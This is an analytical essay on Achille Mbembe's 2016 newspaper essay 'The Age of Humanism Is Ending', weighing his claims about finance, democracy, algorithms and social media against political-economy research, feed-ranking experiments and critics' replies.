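# Achille Mbembe's "The Age of Humanism Is Ending" (2016)

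## The essay of December 2016 and its political argument

*The Age of Humanism Is Ending* (2016) is a political essay of under 1,300 words by Achille Mbembe, a Cameroonian historian and political theorist based in Johannesburg. The South African newspaper Mail & Guardian published it on 22 December 2016. Mbembe predicts that capitalism, led by finance, will break with liberal democracy, that markets and algorithms will determine what counts as knowledge, and that digital media will replace the reasoning citizen with a new kind of human being. The essay came out six weeks after Donald Trump won the US presidential election and six months after British voters chose to leave the European Union. Mbembe mentions neither event, though a line about nations as swamps in need of draining recalls one of Trump's campaign slogans. He gives no data and cites only one thinker by name.

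Mbembe made his reputation with *On the Postcolony* (2000), a study of how rulers and ruled in independent African states came to share the same displays of power. Outside African studies he is best known for the idea of necropolitics, or rule by exposing whole populations to death or to conditions close to it. The essay's byline lists his affiliation as the Wits Institute for Social and Economic Research and gives 2017 as the date for a new book, *The Politics of Enmity*. The French original had appeared in 2016. The English translation followed three years later as *Necropolitics*, according to a survey of his work in the London Review of Books.

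The essay leaves its main terms undefined. Humanism here is the view, tied to the Enlightenment, that human beings are distinct from things and able to reason, choose and govern themselves. In a 2011 book chapter, excerpted as *Democracy as a community of life* (2020), Mbembe had already asked what remains of "the human" in an age of violence, fear and torture. Liberal democracy combines free and fair elections, courts and a legislature that can check the government, and equal civil liberties under the law. It assumes that citizens are humanist subjects, individuals who reason and can limit their own desires. Neoliberal capitalism is an economic order that extends market competition into most areas of life and frees capital from social obligations. Finance capital is wealth that grows through lending, trading and speculation rather than through making goods. Nihilism is the hardest term to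 define because Mbembe uses it only twice. From the context, it means the opposite of humanism, a politics that values winning and destruction over any shared good.

### What Mbembe argues

Mbembe begins by predicting that 2017 will look much like 2016. He expects Gaza to remain an open prison, police in the United States to keep killing Black people, and hundreds of thousands more people to enter American prisons. He expects Europe to keep sliding towards authoritarian rule, and ecological destruction to continue regardless of the agreements governments have signed. He predicts that the war on terror will gradually become a war of extermination between rival forms of nihilism. He also expects more walls, more militarised borders and the return of apartheid "under various guises". Most of these forecasts extend trends that were already visible, so even if they came true, they would do little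 to confirm his explanation of those trends.

Mbembe makes a bolder forecast that inequality will keep growing but class struggle will not revive. Social conflict will increasingly take the form of racism, nationalism, sexism, religious rivalry, xenophobia and homophobia. He expects a moral change to accompany this, a belief that winning is all that matters and that whoever wins is right. He places this belief "especially among the poor", which is odd in an essay about the dominance of finance, and he gives no reason to think that poor people hold it more often than bankers do.

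Mbembe explains these symptoms through a story about the twentieth century. Capitalism and liberal democracy, he argues, were allies that defeated fascism in 1945 and communism some 45 years later. Their fates separated after the Soviet Union dissolved and globalisation arrived. He calls their widening split "the new threat to civilisation". He therefore predicts that the main clash of the first half of this century will set liberal democracy against neoliberal capitalism, the rule of the people against the rule of finance, and humanism against nihilism. He rejects the American political scientist Samuel Huntington's prediction in the 1990s that the main clash would be between religions or civilisations.

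Mbembe lists these three oppositions as if they were one, though it is not obvious that they are. Someone could fear the power of banks over parliaments without thinking that banking is nihilistic. Mbembe links them through a claim about belief. He says finance capital became dominant by "annexing the core of human desires", and so became the first global secular theology, part technology and part religion. In his account, it relied on dogmas that capitalism had reluctantly shared with democracy since the war: individual liberty, market competition, property, and faith in science, technology and reason. He thinks all of these dogmas are now under threat.

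Mbembe says in one place that capitalism and democracy separated after the Cold War, and in another that liberal democracy is by its nature incompatible with the inner logic of finance capitalism. The second claim makes their long alliance hard to explain, and he does not say what changed in the 1990s to end it. Perhaps competition from communism had forced the owners of capital to make concessions to voters, and they stopped making them once that competition ended. This would reconcile the two claims, but it would be an addition to his argument.

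The account of 1945 is also too simple, since the Soviet Union fought on the winning side and Britain and France held colonies. Mbembe's other work is much more critical of the victors. According to a survey in the London Review of Books, he holds that liberal democracies have always relied on hidden brutality, and that necropolitics is democracy's underside rather than its opposite. The survey adds that he still wants to preserve liberal democracy's norms and institutions. That may explain the tone of the essay, in which he defends liberal democracy while knowing that its record is bad.

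Mbembe argues that the new politics draws its support from people harmed by neoliberal capitalism, which has left behind a multitude of "destroyed subjects" who expect a future of violence and threat. They long for certainty, hierarchy, religion and tradition. They want the existing world swept away, and they believe that only a violent struggle to restore their masculinity can save them. They blame its loss on people weaker than themselves, whom they dread becoming. The essay comes closest to offering a mechanism here, in suggesting that economic injury makes people ashamed and that they respond by punishing those below them. Mbembe predicts that the politicians who succeed will be those who speak convincingly to these losers of globalisation. He expects politics to become a "street fight" in which facts and reason count for nothing, and he considers the prospects of a mass politics of the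 left very uncertain.

Finally, Mbembe argues that in a world that makes objects of everybody and every living thing for profit, politics turns into business, and the possibility of politics may disappear. The street fight a few lines earlier seems to involve too much politics rather than none, but the two ideas are consistent if politics means what a humanist would mean by it, people reasoning with one another about a shared good, since neither a fight nor a sale requires that. The final sentence calls the survival of political life "the problem of the 21st century", which sounds like a deliberate echo of the Black American sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois, who in 1903 called the colour line the problem of the twentieth.

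### Why he hesitates to call it fascism

Mbembe thinks the word "fascism" might mislead, unless it means that a state of war inside society has become normal. Even then he sees a paradox, because war dissolves society, and a society permanently at war with itself is hard to conceive. He expects "barely sublimated warfare" under a thin layer of acceptable political activity. Its targets will be the poor, minorities, women, Muslims and disabled people. He sees it as a class war whose nature will be denied, so class remains in his account under other names.

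Mbembe does not explain his caution, but the British cultural theorist Stuart Hall, the only thinker he cites, offers a good reason for it. Mbembe writes that Europe is descending into liberal authoritarianism, or what Hall called authoritarian populism. The Media Education Foundation's *Cultural Studies pioneer Stuart Hall predicted the rise of "authoritarian populism"* quotes Hall's 1979 definition of the term as a form of the capitalist state that, unlike classical fascism, keeps most representative institutions in place and builds active popular consent around itself.

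Hall was writing about Britain and the rise of Margaret Thatcher. In *Authoritarian Populism*, a 1985 reply to critics, he recalled that the term came to him after reading the Marxist theorist Nicos Poulantzas, who had described an "authoritarian statism" in which state control spreads and democratic institutions decay while keeping their outward forms. Hall thought Poulantzas had missed that the New Right won support by campaigning against the state even as it used the state heavily. He also protested that his critics had mistaken his limited project for a general theory. Mbembe applies the term to a whole continent in half a sentence and leaves out the part about popular consent, which mattered most to Hall.

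### Have capitalism and democracy come apart?

Mbembe's political argument rests on this premise, which he asserts without evidence. The relationship between capitalism and democracy has long been debated. Dauderstädt (2019), in *A New Look at Capitalism and Democracy*, recalls that liberals have treated free markets as a precondition of democracy, Marxists have seen the democratic state as a disguised tool of the capitalist class, and social democrats have hoped to use that state to tame capitalism. Mbembe seems closest to the social democrats, but he no longer shares their hope that the state can tame capitalism.

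The German sociologist Wolfgang Streeck made a similar case at book length in *How Will Capitalism End?* (2016). He argues that the "shotgun marriage" capitalism and democracy entered in 1945 is breaking up because the institutions that restrained capitalism have collapsed, and that capitalism's victory over its enemies has left nobody able to rebuild them. His publisher posted an extract, *A Problem with Democracy* (2016), five weeks before Mbembe's essay appeared, and presented another, *Markets vs. Voters*, as a guide to the year of Trump and Brexit.

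Streeck had set out the mechanism in a 2011 article, *The Crises of Democratic Capitalism*. Governments in capitalist democracies have to follow two rules for sharing out resources. One rewards people according to the market value of their contribution, and the other gives them what voters decide they need or have a right to. Neglecting the second rule puts a government's majority at risk, while neglecting the first provokes the owners of capital and harms the economy. Fast growth after the war let governments satisfy both. When growth slowed, they postponed the conflict with inflation in the 1970s, public debt in the 1980s and easy private credit from the 1990s. The crash of 2008 and the rescue of the banks then left states with such large new debts that even a small rise in interest rates could ruin them. Streeck concluded that democratic states were turning into debt collectors for a global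 oligarchy of investors.

This gives Mbembe the mechanism he lacks but weakens his own version of the argument. In Streeck's account, finance disciplines governments by lending to them, which requires no special hold on human desires. Streeck also dates the start of the trouble to the 1970s, well before the Soviet collapse, so the loss of a communist rival cannot have caused it, though it may have made it worse. In *Taking back control?*, Streeck (2024) argues that the order the United States proclaimed after that collapse proved impossible to govern democratically.

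The political economists Torben Iversen and David Soskice (2019), in *Democracy and Prosperity*, reject this view entirely and name Streeck among their opponents. They argue that advanced capitalism and democracy generally support each other. Advanced firms depend on skilled workers who are concentrated in particular cities and regions, where they learn from one another knowledge that is hard to write down. The firms have to go where those workers are, and cannot credibly threaten to leave. The workers benefit when the firms succeed, and so do parents who hope their children will join them. Together these voters are numerous enough to decide elections, and they reward governments that pay for education and research and that make firms compete.

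Iversen and Soskice reproduce Eurostat estimates showing that capital tax revenue rose as a share of the capital base in ten of fourteen western European countries between 1995 and 2015 (from 2000 for Ireland and Spain). It rose from 36 to 52.7 per cent in France, but fell from 19.6 to 12.1 per cent in the Netherlands. If mobile capital could dictate to elected governments, taxes on capital should have fallen. Inequality grew in the rich democracies, but from 1985 to 2010 the median disposable income in most of them stayed at about the same proportion of the mean, so the middle kept up with growth. The poor fell behind, and Iversen and Soskice blame democracy for this rather than capital, since a middle-class majority has little reason of its own to compensate the poor.

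These figures are evidence against the broad claim that capitalism has separated from democracy, at least in rich countries up to about 2015. They are weaker evidence against the narrower claim about finance. Iversen and Soskice write about knowledge-based firms, and they concede that short-term financial holdings limit how far governments can borrow or devalue, though they call these limits self-imposed. Their argument also covers only the advanced democracies. They say that in middle-income countries the state is generally weak and capital is strong, which is close to what Mbembe fears for everyone.

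Mbembe's view of the angry losers is close to that of Iversen and Soskice, who trace populism to families who see no way to move up. They suggest that populists are, if anything, more hostile than others to helping the poor, much as Mbembe's destroyed subjects despise the weak. But they disagree with Mbembe about how far populism can go. Iversen and Soskice expected that populist parties would never reach a majority, and judged them a serious problem for democracy but not a serious threat to it.

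That judgement looks weaker now. *Democracy Report 2026*, the V-Dem Institute's annual survey (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), counts 87 democracies at the end of 2025, down from a peak of 95 in 2016, the year of Mbembe's essay. The 92 autocracies contain 74 per cent of the world's people, while 7 per cent live in liberal democracies. In 2025 the United States lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years, although its elections have not deteriorated so far. Over the ten years to 2025, freedom of expression worsened in 44 countries and improved in eleven.

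Mbembe was right, then, that democracy would decline, and he said so when the number of democracies was at its highest. But the decline does not by itself show that finance is the cause. V-Dem's index covers elections, courts, legislatures and civil liberties, but not the power of investors. The cases also differ considerably. Soldiers seized power in the Sahel, while a president in the United States concentrated power in his own office. The dates do not fit easily with a split in the early 1990s either, since Nord and colleagues count 52 countries where freedom of expression improved between 1990 and 2000 and only five where it worsened. A defender of Mbembe could answer that the split took decades to affect institutions. Supporting that answer would require evidence that democracy declined more in countries where finance has a stronger hold over government.

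## How markets, algorithms and social media are said to remake the person

Mbembe thinks that people themselves are changing, not only the relationship between capitalism and democracy. He explains how in about 350 words in the middle of the Mail & Guardian essay. He argues that the market, through algorithms, extends calculation to people until they count only as sets of statistics. He also makes an argument about desire, in which social media produces people who no longer hold anything back. He doesn't separate the two arguments, and he treats the result as a single "new kind of human", formed by digital technologies and by what he calls computational media, the devices and platforms through which people now see and speak.

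Mbembe writes about algorithms, big data, Facebook, Instagram and Twitter, all of which a newspaper reader in 2016 already knew. He never names artificial intelligence, robots, automation or neuroscience.

### From knowledge for sale to people as statistics

Mbembe first predicts that knowledge will come to mean knowledge for the market. This trend is plausible, since whoever pays for research influences which questions researchers ask. He then predicts that people will "re-imagine" the market as the main way of validating truth, but this does not follow from the first prediction. A drug company may study baldness rather than malaria because bald men have more money to spend on a cure, but their spending does not determine whether the cure works. Mbembe needs the further premise that markets are better than experts or public debate at establishing what is true. The economist Friedrich Hayek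 came close to this premise in the 1940s, when he argued that prices combine scattered knowledge that no planner could collect. Perhaps Mbembe means only that many people will come to believe something like this premise, which is more plausible.

His next claim, that markets are turning into algorithmic structures, does not depend on the earlier ones. It was a fair description of 2016, when computer programs already placed many of the orders on stock exchanges and ran the auctions for online advertising. But he concludes from it that only algorithmic knowledge will be useful, which is the weakest step in his argument. A trading program can make money because somebody knows that a mine has flooded, which is not algorithmic knowledge. His conclusion would hold only if algorithms could not use anything that people learn by other means. His claim about markets supports the more modest conclusion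 that people will have to turn what they know into data before an algorithmic market can use it.

The modest version still partly supports Mbembe's next claim, that statistical inferences will be all that count, "instead of people with body, history and flesh". If a market that runs on data decides something about a person, the decision will depend on data about that person and others like them. But juries, teachers and families also make decisions about people, so to support the whole claim Mbembe would have to show that they are coming to work like markets too.

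Finally, Mbembe says that contempt will extend to anyone who has nothing to sell, which he attributes to the merging of knowledge, technology and markets. But buyers mostly ignore people who have nothing to sell. To feel contempt for them, someone has to think that a person's price measures their worth, and Mbembe describes that attitude only earlier in the essay, when he discusses the belief that whoever wins is right. Social media also complicate the claim, because an unemployed man who spends six hours a day on his phone may have nothing to sell, but Facebook can still sell his attention to advertisers.

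### A loan application

A credit score shows how these steps might fit together. Suppose a woman asks to borrow 1,000 dollars for a year at 10 per cent interest. The lender gains 100 dollars if she repays and expects to lose 600 if she defaults. It expects a profit only if her probability of default, p, makes 100 × (1 − p) greater than 600 × p, so p has to be below one in seven, or about 14 per cent. The lender cannot observe p, so it looks at past borrowers with similar records, finds that 20 per cent of them defaulted, and turns her down.

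Her record shows three payments missed while she was nursing her mother. Her mother has since died, so the cause will not recur, but the form has no place to say this. The lender refused her because of what other people did, although four out of five people with her score would have repaid. The refusal is still sensible by the lender's own standard, since it would lose an average of 40 dollars on each loan to someone with her score.

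Credit scoring is close to what Mbembe describes. The lender wants to know only whether a loan to an applicant will be profitable. It judges its scoring model by profits, not by whether the score is fair to her. It can use only information that fits the model, so an applicant who has never borrowed may have no score.

The example also suggests that Mbembe exaggerates. Three missed payments are part of the woman's history, though a small part. Lenders in the United States were using statistical scores decades before Facebook existed, so the practice is not specific to the age of social media. The older method did not always treat applicants humanely either, since a loan officer who could see an applicant's "body, history and flesh" could also turn them down for being Black or a woman. A score that draws on the records of such lending may repeat the discrimination. Mbembe has written so much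 about race that it is surprising he does not mention this earlier discrimination.

Mbembe then turns from calculation to the citizen. He predicts that the "consciously deliberating and choosing consumer" will replace the rational subject of the Enlightenment, who was capable of deliberation and choice. The wording is odd because both deliberate and choose, so the difference must lie in what they deliberate about. A citizen voting on whether the city should build a clinic has to think about who will use it and who will pay for it, and has to accept the result even if the vote goes the other way. A consumer choosing between two private clinics doesn't have to justify the choice to anyone. On this reading, people will reason as well as before but lose the habit of making decisions together.

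### The lecture of 2015

Mbembe had made the market part of this argument a year earlier in *Decolonizing Knowledge and the Question of the Archive*, written for public lectures in Johannesburg and conversations with the student movement Rhodes Must Fall. The students had just brought down the statue of the British imperialist Cecil Rhodes at the University of Cape Town. Mbembe was responding to the newspaper editor Ferial Haffajee, who by his account thought South Africans were fighting over the past because they could not build a future. He thought the future she had in mind mostly meant becoming an entrepreneur and a good consumer. He asked whether this was the only future left, one in which every human being is a market actor, every institution operates as a firm, and ratings and rankings measure people as human capital.

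Mbembe's evidence comes from universities. Under the heading "The quantified subject" he describes academics who compile files counting their publications, conference papers, committees, courses and students. He says students pursue credits instead of knowledge and become customers. The university examples clarify claims that are vague in the essay. Knowledge for the market means research that serves internationally mobile capital. Contempt for people with nothing to sell has a counterpart in what Mbembe calls global apartheid in higher education, where a few "world class" universities train an elite and "global bush colleges" turn out indebted students for low-paid work or unemployment.

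In the lecture, though, he blames "statistical reason and the mania for assessment", which an administrator can practise with paper forms. He discusses digital technologies mainly at the end, along with finance, genomics and neuroscience, in a passage about new kinds of racism. The emphasis on algorithms is therefore new in 2016, and the step in the argument that depends on them is the weakest. The lecture is also more practical, because he concedes that universities may never get rid of measurement and asks for better ways of measuring, whereas the essay offers no remedy.

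A larger difference concerns humanism itself, which Mbembe wanted to overcome in 2015. He told his audience that human beings are no longer a category apart from objects, and that they should give up their dreams of mastery and share the planet with other species. In the essay he links a growing "anti-humanist stance" with contempt for democracy. The two positions are compatible if he wants moral concern to include the rest of nature and fears that markets will reduce people to objects. But someone who read only the essay would think he is a more conventional humanist than he is.

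### Repression, sublimation and social media

The argument about desire borrows the terms "repression" and "sublimation" from psychoanalysis. Repression keeps an unacceptable idea or desire out of a person's awareness. Sigmund Freud's *The Ego and the Id* (1923) traces the concept of the unconscious to repression. Patients resisted when an analyst tried to bring certain ideas to light, and Freud inferred that the same force had been keeping those ideas out of consciousness. Sublimation redirects a desire, and *On Narcissism* (1914) defines it as an instinct turning towards an aim remote from sexual satisfaction. Art and scholarship are the usual examples.

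Mbembe argues that, until recently, living together meant keeping watch over the unconscious. People watched over themselves or gave authorities the right to do it for them. They could not satisfy every desire or say everything they thought, and this restraint made sublimation possible. He calls the capacity to limit oneself "the essence of one's freedom and the freedom of all". This connects his psychology to his politics, because a democracy depends on losers who accept defeat and winners who tolerate criticism.

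Mbembe calls social media "the new infrastructures of the unconscious", which presumably means that they carry people's impulses. An angry thought that once went no further can now reach an audience in seconds. In his account, the unconscious can now "roam free", and people no longer need to sublimate. He also says that the idea of "clean slates in the unconscious" dominates the age of Facebook, though it is hard to tell what he means by this.

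Mbembe connects this to contempt for democracy through the word "mediation", which he says people now believe they can do without. Mediation could mean the pause between a person's impulse and act, or the parties, newspapers, parliaments and courts that stand between what a voter wants and what becomes law. Someone used to instant expression might regard all of these as obstructions and prefer a leader who promises to remove them. The idea is suggestive, but it uses one word for two different things. Plenty of people are rude online and still accept the result of an election, so Mbembe would have to show that the habit of instant expression carries over into politics.

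He also uses Freud loosely. Freud treated sublimation as a way of avoiding repression, while Mbembe says that the main function of repression was to prepare for sublimation. Freud's patients did not know what they were repressing, while the vigilance Mbembe describes sounds more like ordinary self-control or censorship. And once somebody has posted an impulse publicly, it is hardly unconscious any more. These problems matter little if the vocabulary is a metaphor for the claim that social media have weakened restraint, but that claim is empirical and he offers no evidence for it.

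The German-American philosopher Herbert Marcuse described a similar change in *One-Dimensional Man* (Marcuse, 1964), calling it "repressive desublimation". He argued that advanced industrial societies no longer needed to make people redirect their desires into higher culture, because satisfying those desires directly made people obedient. He was writing in the age of television, so if he was right, the "post-repressive era" began long before Facebook. This is compatible with Mbembe's view, since he says only that new media are partly responsible. But Mbembe expects the new human beings to be ready for a fight, whereas Marcuse thought consumers would be content.

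### One new human or two?

In his argument about calculation, Mbembe describes a consumer who deliberates consciously, but in his argument about desire he describes a social media user who follows an unconscious that roams free. It is hard to see how one person could be both, or why a society of careful shoppers would end in the street fight he predicts.

The best way to reconcile them is to look at how the platforms make money. Facebook and Twitter have earned most of their revenue from advertising, so they gain when people spend more time on them, and strong emotions tend to hold people's attention. When someone posts an angry outburst, the company's software uses it to predict what will hold that person's attention next. The more freely people express themselves, the more data the company has for these predictions. Users would then imagine themselves as deliberating consumers while the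 company works on their impulses. This brings Mbembe closer to Marcuse, who also thought the release of desire served the people who profited from it.

Mbembe does not offer this reconciliation. He never mentions advertising or how platforms choose which posts to show. The closest he comes is his remark, several paragraphs earlier, that finance capital annexed "the core of human desires".

### What happens when researchers change the feed

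Researchers can test parts of the reconciled version. William Brady of Northwestern University and his colleagues built their own feeds for Bluesky, a social network whose open design lets outsiders do this. They randomly assigned 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. One ranked posts by the engagement they were likely to attract, as X and Meta do. Another showed the newest posts first, and the third reduced the influence of the most extreme users. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), moral outrage and political content were roughly 37 per cent higher in the engagement feed than in the newest-first feed before the election, and nearly 80 per cent higher after it.

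Ranking for engagement does bring outrage to the surface, as the reconciliation requires. But the people who saw more of it did not significantly change what they posted, liked or shared, so social media did not measurably dissolve their restraint in these two months. Users of the engagement feed also underestimated how inappropriate other people found toxic posts. Many of these users evidently still disapproved of such posts, but the feed misled them about one another. Brady says that a small number of extreme users write a disproportionate share of the toxic posts, which is hard to reconcile with a general release of the unconscious. Bluesky's users lean to the left, however, and the result might differ elsewhere.

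In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested whether the feed changes users' political opinions. In the summer of 2023 they paid active American users of X to spend about seven weeks on either its algorithmic feed or its chronological one, assigned at random, and 4,965 people completed the study. Among those who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved an index of views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, roughly enough to take someone from the middle of the group to the 55th percentile. About 25 per cent of those who switched thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, against 20 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off for people who already used it had no comparable effect. Neither change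 affected which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other side.

Gauthier and colleagues think the effect of switching the algorithm on may persist after it is switched off because it led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following. They caution that people who choose a chronological feed may also differ in ways the study did not measure. One of their findings bears on Mbembe's remark about mediation. Posts from news organisations appeared 58 per cent less often in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, while posts from political activists appeared 27 per cent more often. On X, at least, the algorithm did make one of the old mediators less prominent. But it moved opinion in a particular direction, mostly among Republicans and independents, which looks more like persuasion than a loss of self-control.

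Other experiments have found small effects on hostility between parties. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues studied 1,256 American users of X for ten days during the 2024 campaign. They used a language model to find posts expressing hostility to the other party or to democratic norms, and moved them up or down in people's feeds. The earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), gives the results on a scale from 0 to 100. People who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than a control group, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Anger rose or fell with exposure by about five points while people were using the feed, but a survey after the experiment found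 no lasting difference in emotion.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a longer test in which 9,386 people on Facebook, X and Reddit received either the usual feed or one of five alternatives meant to be more constructive. Over six months, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. They had no significant effect on support for partisan violence, the outcome closest to the warlike politics that Mbembe predicts.

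The four experiments test only whether reordering posts for days or months changes what American adults see, do online or tell a survey. Mbembe is asking the much broader question of whether life inside digital media turns people everywhere into a different kind of person. The control groups used social media too, so the experiments cannot show what people would be like without it. Effects of two degrees might add up over twenty years, or they might fade as people get used to a new feed. Warmth towards Republicans or Democrats is also not a measure of the capacity for self-limitation that Mbembe thinks people are losing. A closer test would compare people who grew up with these platforms to similar people who did not, and measure how readily each group accepts losing a vote.

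## How the essay travelled and what readers disputed

A Spanish translation appeared on 31 December 2016, nine days after the original. In January 2017 the Instituto Humanitas Unisinos, part of a Jesuit university in southern Brazil, posted a Portuguese one, *A era do humanismo está terminando*. The University of São Paulo's course platform holds an August 2019 printout of the Portuguese text, so a teacher there may have assigned it. Also in January 2017, the University of the Witwatersrand, where Mbembe works, posted the opening of the Mail & Guardian text with a link to the rest. On 3 January the British political theorist Stuart Elden posted the first four paragraphs of the same text on his blog, where one reader reported sharing the article with family and colleagues.

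This evidence doesn't show how many people read the essay. Both English excerpts stop before Mbembe mentions finance, algorithms or social media, and neither contains the word "humanism" outside the title. Someone who read only an excerpt would have taken the essay for a list of grim political forecasts.

In 2020 the Argentine sociology journal *7 Ensayos* reprinted the whole essay in Spanish as *La era del humanismo está terminando*, translated by Gonzalo Díaz Letelier. Mbembe writes that people once believed the liberal individual could be the subject of democracy. Díaz Letelier mistranslates "subject" as *tema*, meaning a topic, which changes the sentence from one about who can govern to one about what democracies discuss.

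### The dialogue in The Wire

The fullest direct reply is a conversation in the Indian news site The Wire between the poet and political scientist Manash Firaq Bhattacharjee and the historian Anil Persaud, who both taught at Ambedkar University in New Delhi. WISER, Mbembe's institute, mentions the reply on an undated page titled *Achille Mbembe, 'The Age of Humanism is Ending'*.

Persaud begins by granting that Mbembe "often gets it right". But he keeps asking "So what?", meaning what should anyone do after accepting the forecast. He says the essay depressed him less because humanism is ending than because this kind of writing makes people cry over its obituary. He recalls that Stuart Hall, whom Mbembe cites, understood politics as a practice "without guarantees". This is a good point against the essay, since Mbembe writes almost every prediction in the plain future tense. If political outcomes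 are as open as Hall thought, a forecast ought to include what people could do to prevent it.

Bhattacharjee then asks whether the essay might make readers passive by showing them only their limits. He suggests that Mbembe, by setting out the dangers clearly, is helping people work out a response. Persaud says he would not accuse Mbembe of overlooking the question. Bhattacharjee's defence is fair, because people can hardly respond to a danger they have not noticed. But a diagnosis helps most when it identifies a cause that somebody can act on, and here the essay is weak. If finance rules by capturing human desires, it is hard to know where to start. In Streeck's account, the cause is the debt that states owe to investors, which a government could at least try to reduce.

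One of Persaud's complaints depends on a misquotation. He says that Mbembe leaves "the weak" behind too quickly and thinks they "do not want to become". In the Mail & Guardian text, the phrase is "the weak they do not want to become", and "they" are the destroyed subjects. Díaz Letelier translates this correctly into Spanish. By cutting the phrase, Persaud turns a remark about the fears of angry men into one about the passivity of their victims. A different version of his complaint still holds, because the weak appear in the essay only as targets and Mbembe never says what they might want or do.

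Bhattacharjee's most useful objection is that the "new kind of human" may describe people the system has co-opted, but that resistance will continue. He says it would be safer to predict that the new human will coexist with the liberal individual and that contact between them will create new problems. The small effects in the experiments on social media feeds fit this prediction better than wholesale replacement. Yet coexistence would not remove the danger that worries Mbembe. Even if most citizens still reason and restrain themselves, a democracy can fail when enough of the others are willing to fight and the majority is divided about how to respond.

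Persaud and Bhattacharjee both doubt that the era is as new as Mbembe suggests. Persaud objects to the word "first" in "first global secular theology" and asks why anyone needs to keep count. Bhattacharjee agrees, but he wrongly says that Mbembe calls the era "first". Mbembe applies the word to finance capital's becoming a theology. That narrower claim is doubtful too, because communism also promised salvation without God and had believers on every continent. Persaud adds that the new human may not be new either. He sees all politics as a struggle over who the new human will be allowed to be.

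Persaud's own candidate is a woman with a rock for a pillow who strips naked in front of a bank because it will not exchange her two old 500-rupee notes without valid identification. The Indian government had withdrawn those notes in November 2016. She fits the essay better than Persaud suggests, since the bank will deal with her only through a document. But an elected government cancelled her money, which does not obviously fit Mbembe's opposition between the rule of finance and the rule of the people.

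Bhattacharjee also thinks Mbembe reads the present too selectively, citing the struggles over caste in India. Followers of B. R. Ambedkar, who led the Dalits (the people at the bottom of the caste order), have made the Indian left admit that history is about more than class. Bhattacharjee concedes that such struggles may not change the course of capital, but he thinks they are as significant as the global trends. This is a real gap, since the essay mentions no movement against racism, sexism or religious hatred, although Mbembe had addressed the students of Rhodes Must Fall only a year before. Mbembe calls the future of left-wing mass politics very uncertain, and Bhattacharjee welcomes this uncertainty because it will force people to widen what they mean by "progressive".

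### Which humanism is ending?

Bhattacharjee and Persaud do not ask which humanism Mbembe has in mind. The question matters because he also criticised humanism outside the 2015 lecture. In Eurozine's *What is postcolonial thinking?* (2008), an interview he gave to the French magazine *Esprit*, he attacks what he calls a colonial conception of reason, humanism and universalism. Following the Martinican poet Aimé Césaire, he asks how Europeans could profess faith in man while sacrificing the lives and labour of the people they colonised. He calls race "the beast" of European humanism, which believes it can have value only if others have none. He goes further in the 2011 chapter, writing that in the heyday of conquest humanism was itself a racially exclusive doctrine, which rested on the belief that "a difference of colour was a difference of species".

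In the essay, by contrast, the end of humanism is a loss. Mbembe mentions the "humanistic and Enlightenment" idea of the rational subject without saying whom it excluded. The freedom he ties to self-restraint depended partly on people delegating authority over themselves. Colonised people had not delegated that authority, and in the *Esprit* interview he describes colonial law as a way of starting and continuing wars. So by his own account, not everyone had the freedom he mourns in 2016.

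Mbembe may have criticised humanism and still mourned its end because he wanted it remade. In the Eurozine text he says that criticising European humanism is "not an end in itself". The aim is to prepare for a politics that recognises the other person as fundamentally human, and for a humanity that will emerge once colonial ideas of racial difference have gone. In the 2011 chapter he calls for a "critical humanism", a commitment to the possibilities of life, and finds an attempt at it in South Africa's post-apartheid constitution, whose underlying principle he describes as *ubuntu*, or human mutuality. On this reading, the promise of European humanism was made to everybody but kept only for a few. Mbembe could mourn it in 2016 because finance and its angry victims were both abandoning the promise before it had been kept for everyone else.

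Mbembe takes a similar position on reason. In *Thoughts on the planetary* (Nilsen, 2019), an interview recorded in 2018, Nilsen asked him about the movement to decolonise universities. Mbembe answered that reason has a history of violence and needs reform, but that a curriculum for the whole planet must salvage what remains of it as a faculty all people share. He also criticised activists who hold that nobody can understand a pain they have not felt. He said that being human includes the possibility of becoming someone else, and called the activists' view of the self "antihuman". That view resembles the essay's "anti-humanist stance", though the activists share many of his aims.

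The South African scholar Nasrin Olla makes the fullest case for a remade humanism in *Metamorphic Humanity*, a review of Mbembe's *Critique of Black Reason* (published in French in 2013 and in English in 2017). She quotes the essay's closing lines and treats the book as a reflection on the same problem, whether political life can survive when every relationship is measured in market terms. The book adds a history that the essay lacks. The Atlantic slave trade turned Africans into merchandise while they remained human beings. Mbembe argues that neoliberal capitalism now extends something like this condition to other people, who must market themselves or be discarded, a process he calls the "becoming black of the world". If he is right, the new kind of human the essay describes has a long history, much as Persaud suspected.

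Mbembe also finds hope in this history, because it includes the ways people survived. Olla points to his chapter on the novelists Amos Tutuola of Nigeria and Sony Labou Tansi of Congo. Tutuola's characters turn into animals or other people to escape death. In Tansi's *Life and a Half*, a man whose torturer has torn him apart refuses to die that death. Olla argues that Mbembe derives from such sources a "humanism-to-come", in which being human is always a process and difference is what people have in common. This idea is very different from the essay's self-controlled citizen, since the essay presents becoming something else, which keeps people alive in the novels, as something to fear.

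Olla herself thinks Mbembe's style leads him to exaggerate, for example when he warns that human beings may become animate things made of digital data. She says the human was never a stable foundation for any humanism, so changes to it are no cause for alarm. She would rather ask which forms of power are dehumanising which people. She partly excuses the exaggeration as an invitation to think about Africa's place in the world. It is harder to excuse in the newspaper essay, where Mbembe says outright that a new kind of human will triumph. Olla also notes that almost all the Black thinkers he relies on are men, and regrets that he does not engage with American scholars such as Saidiya Hartman, who argues that slavery still shapes Black people's chances of health, education and a long life.

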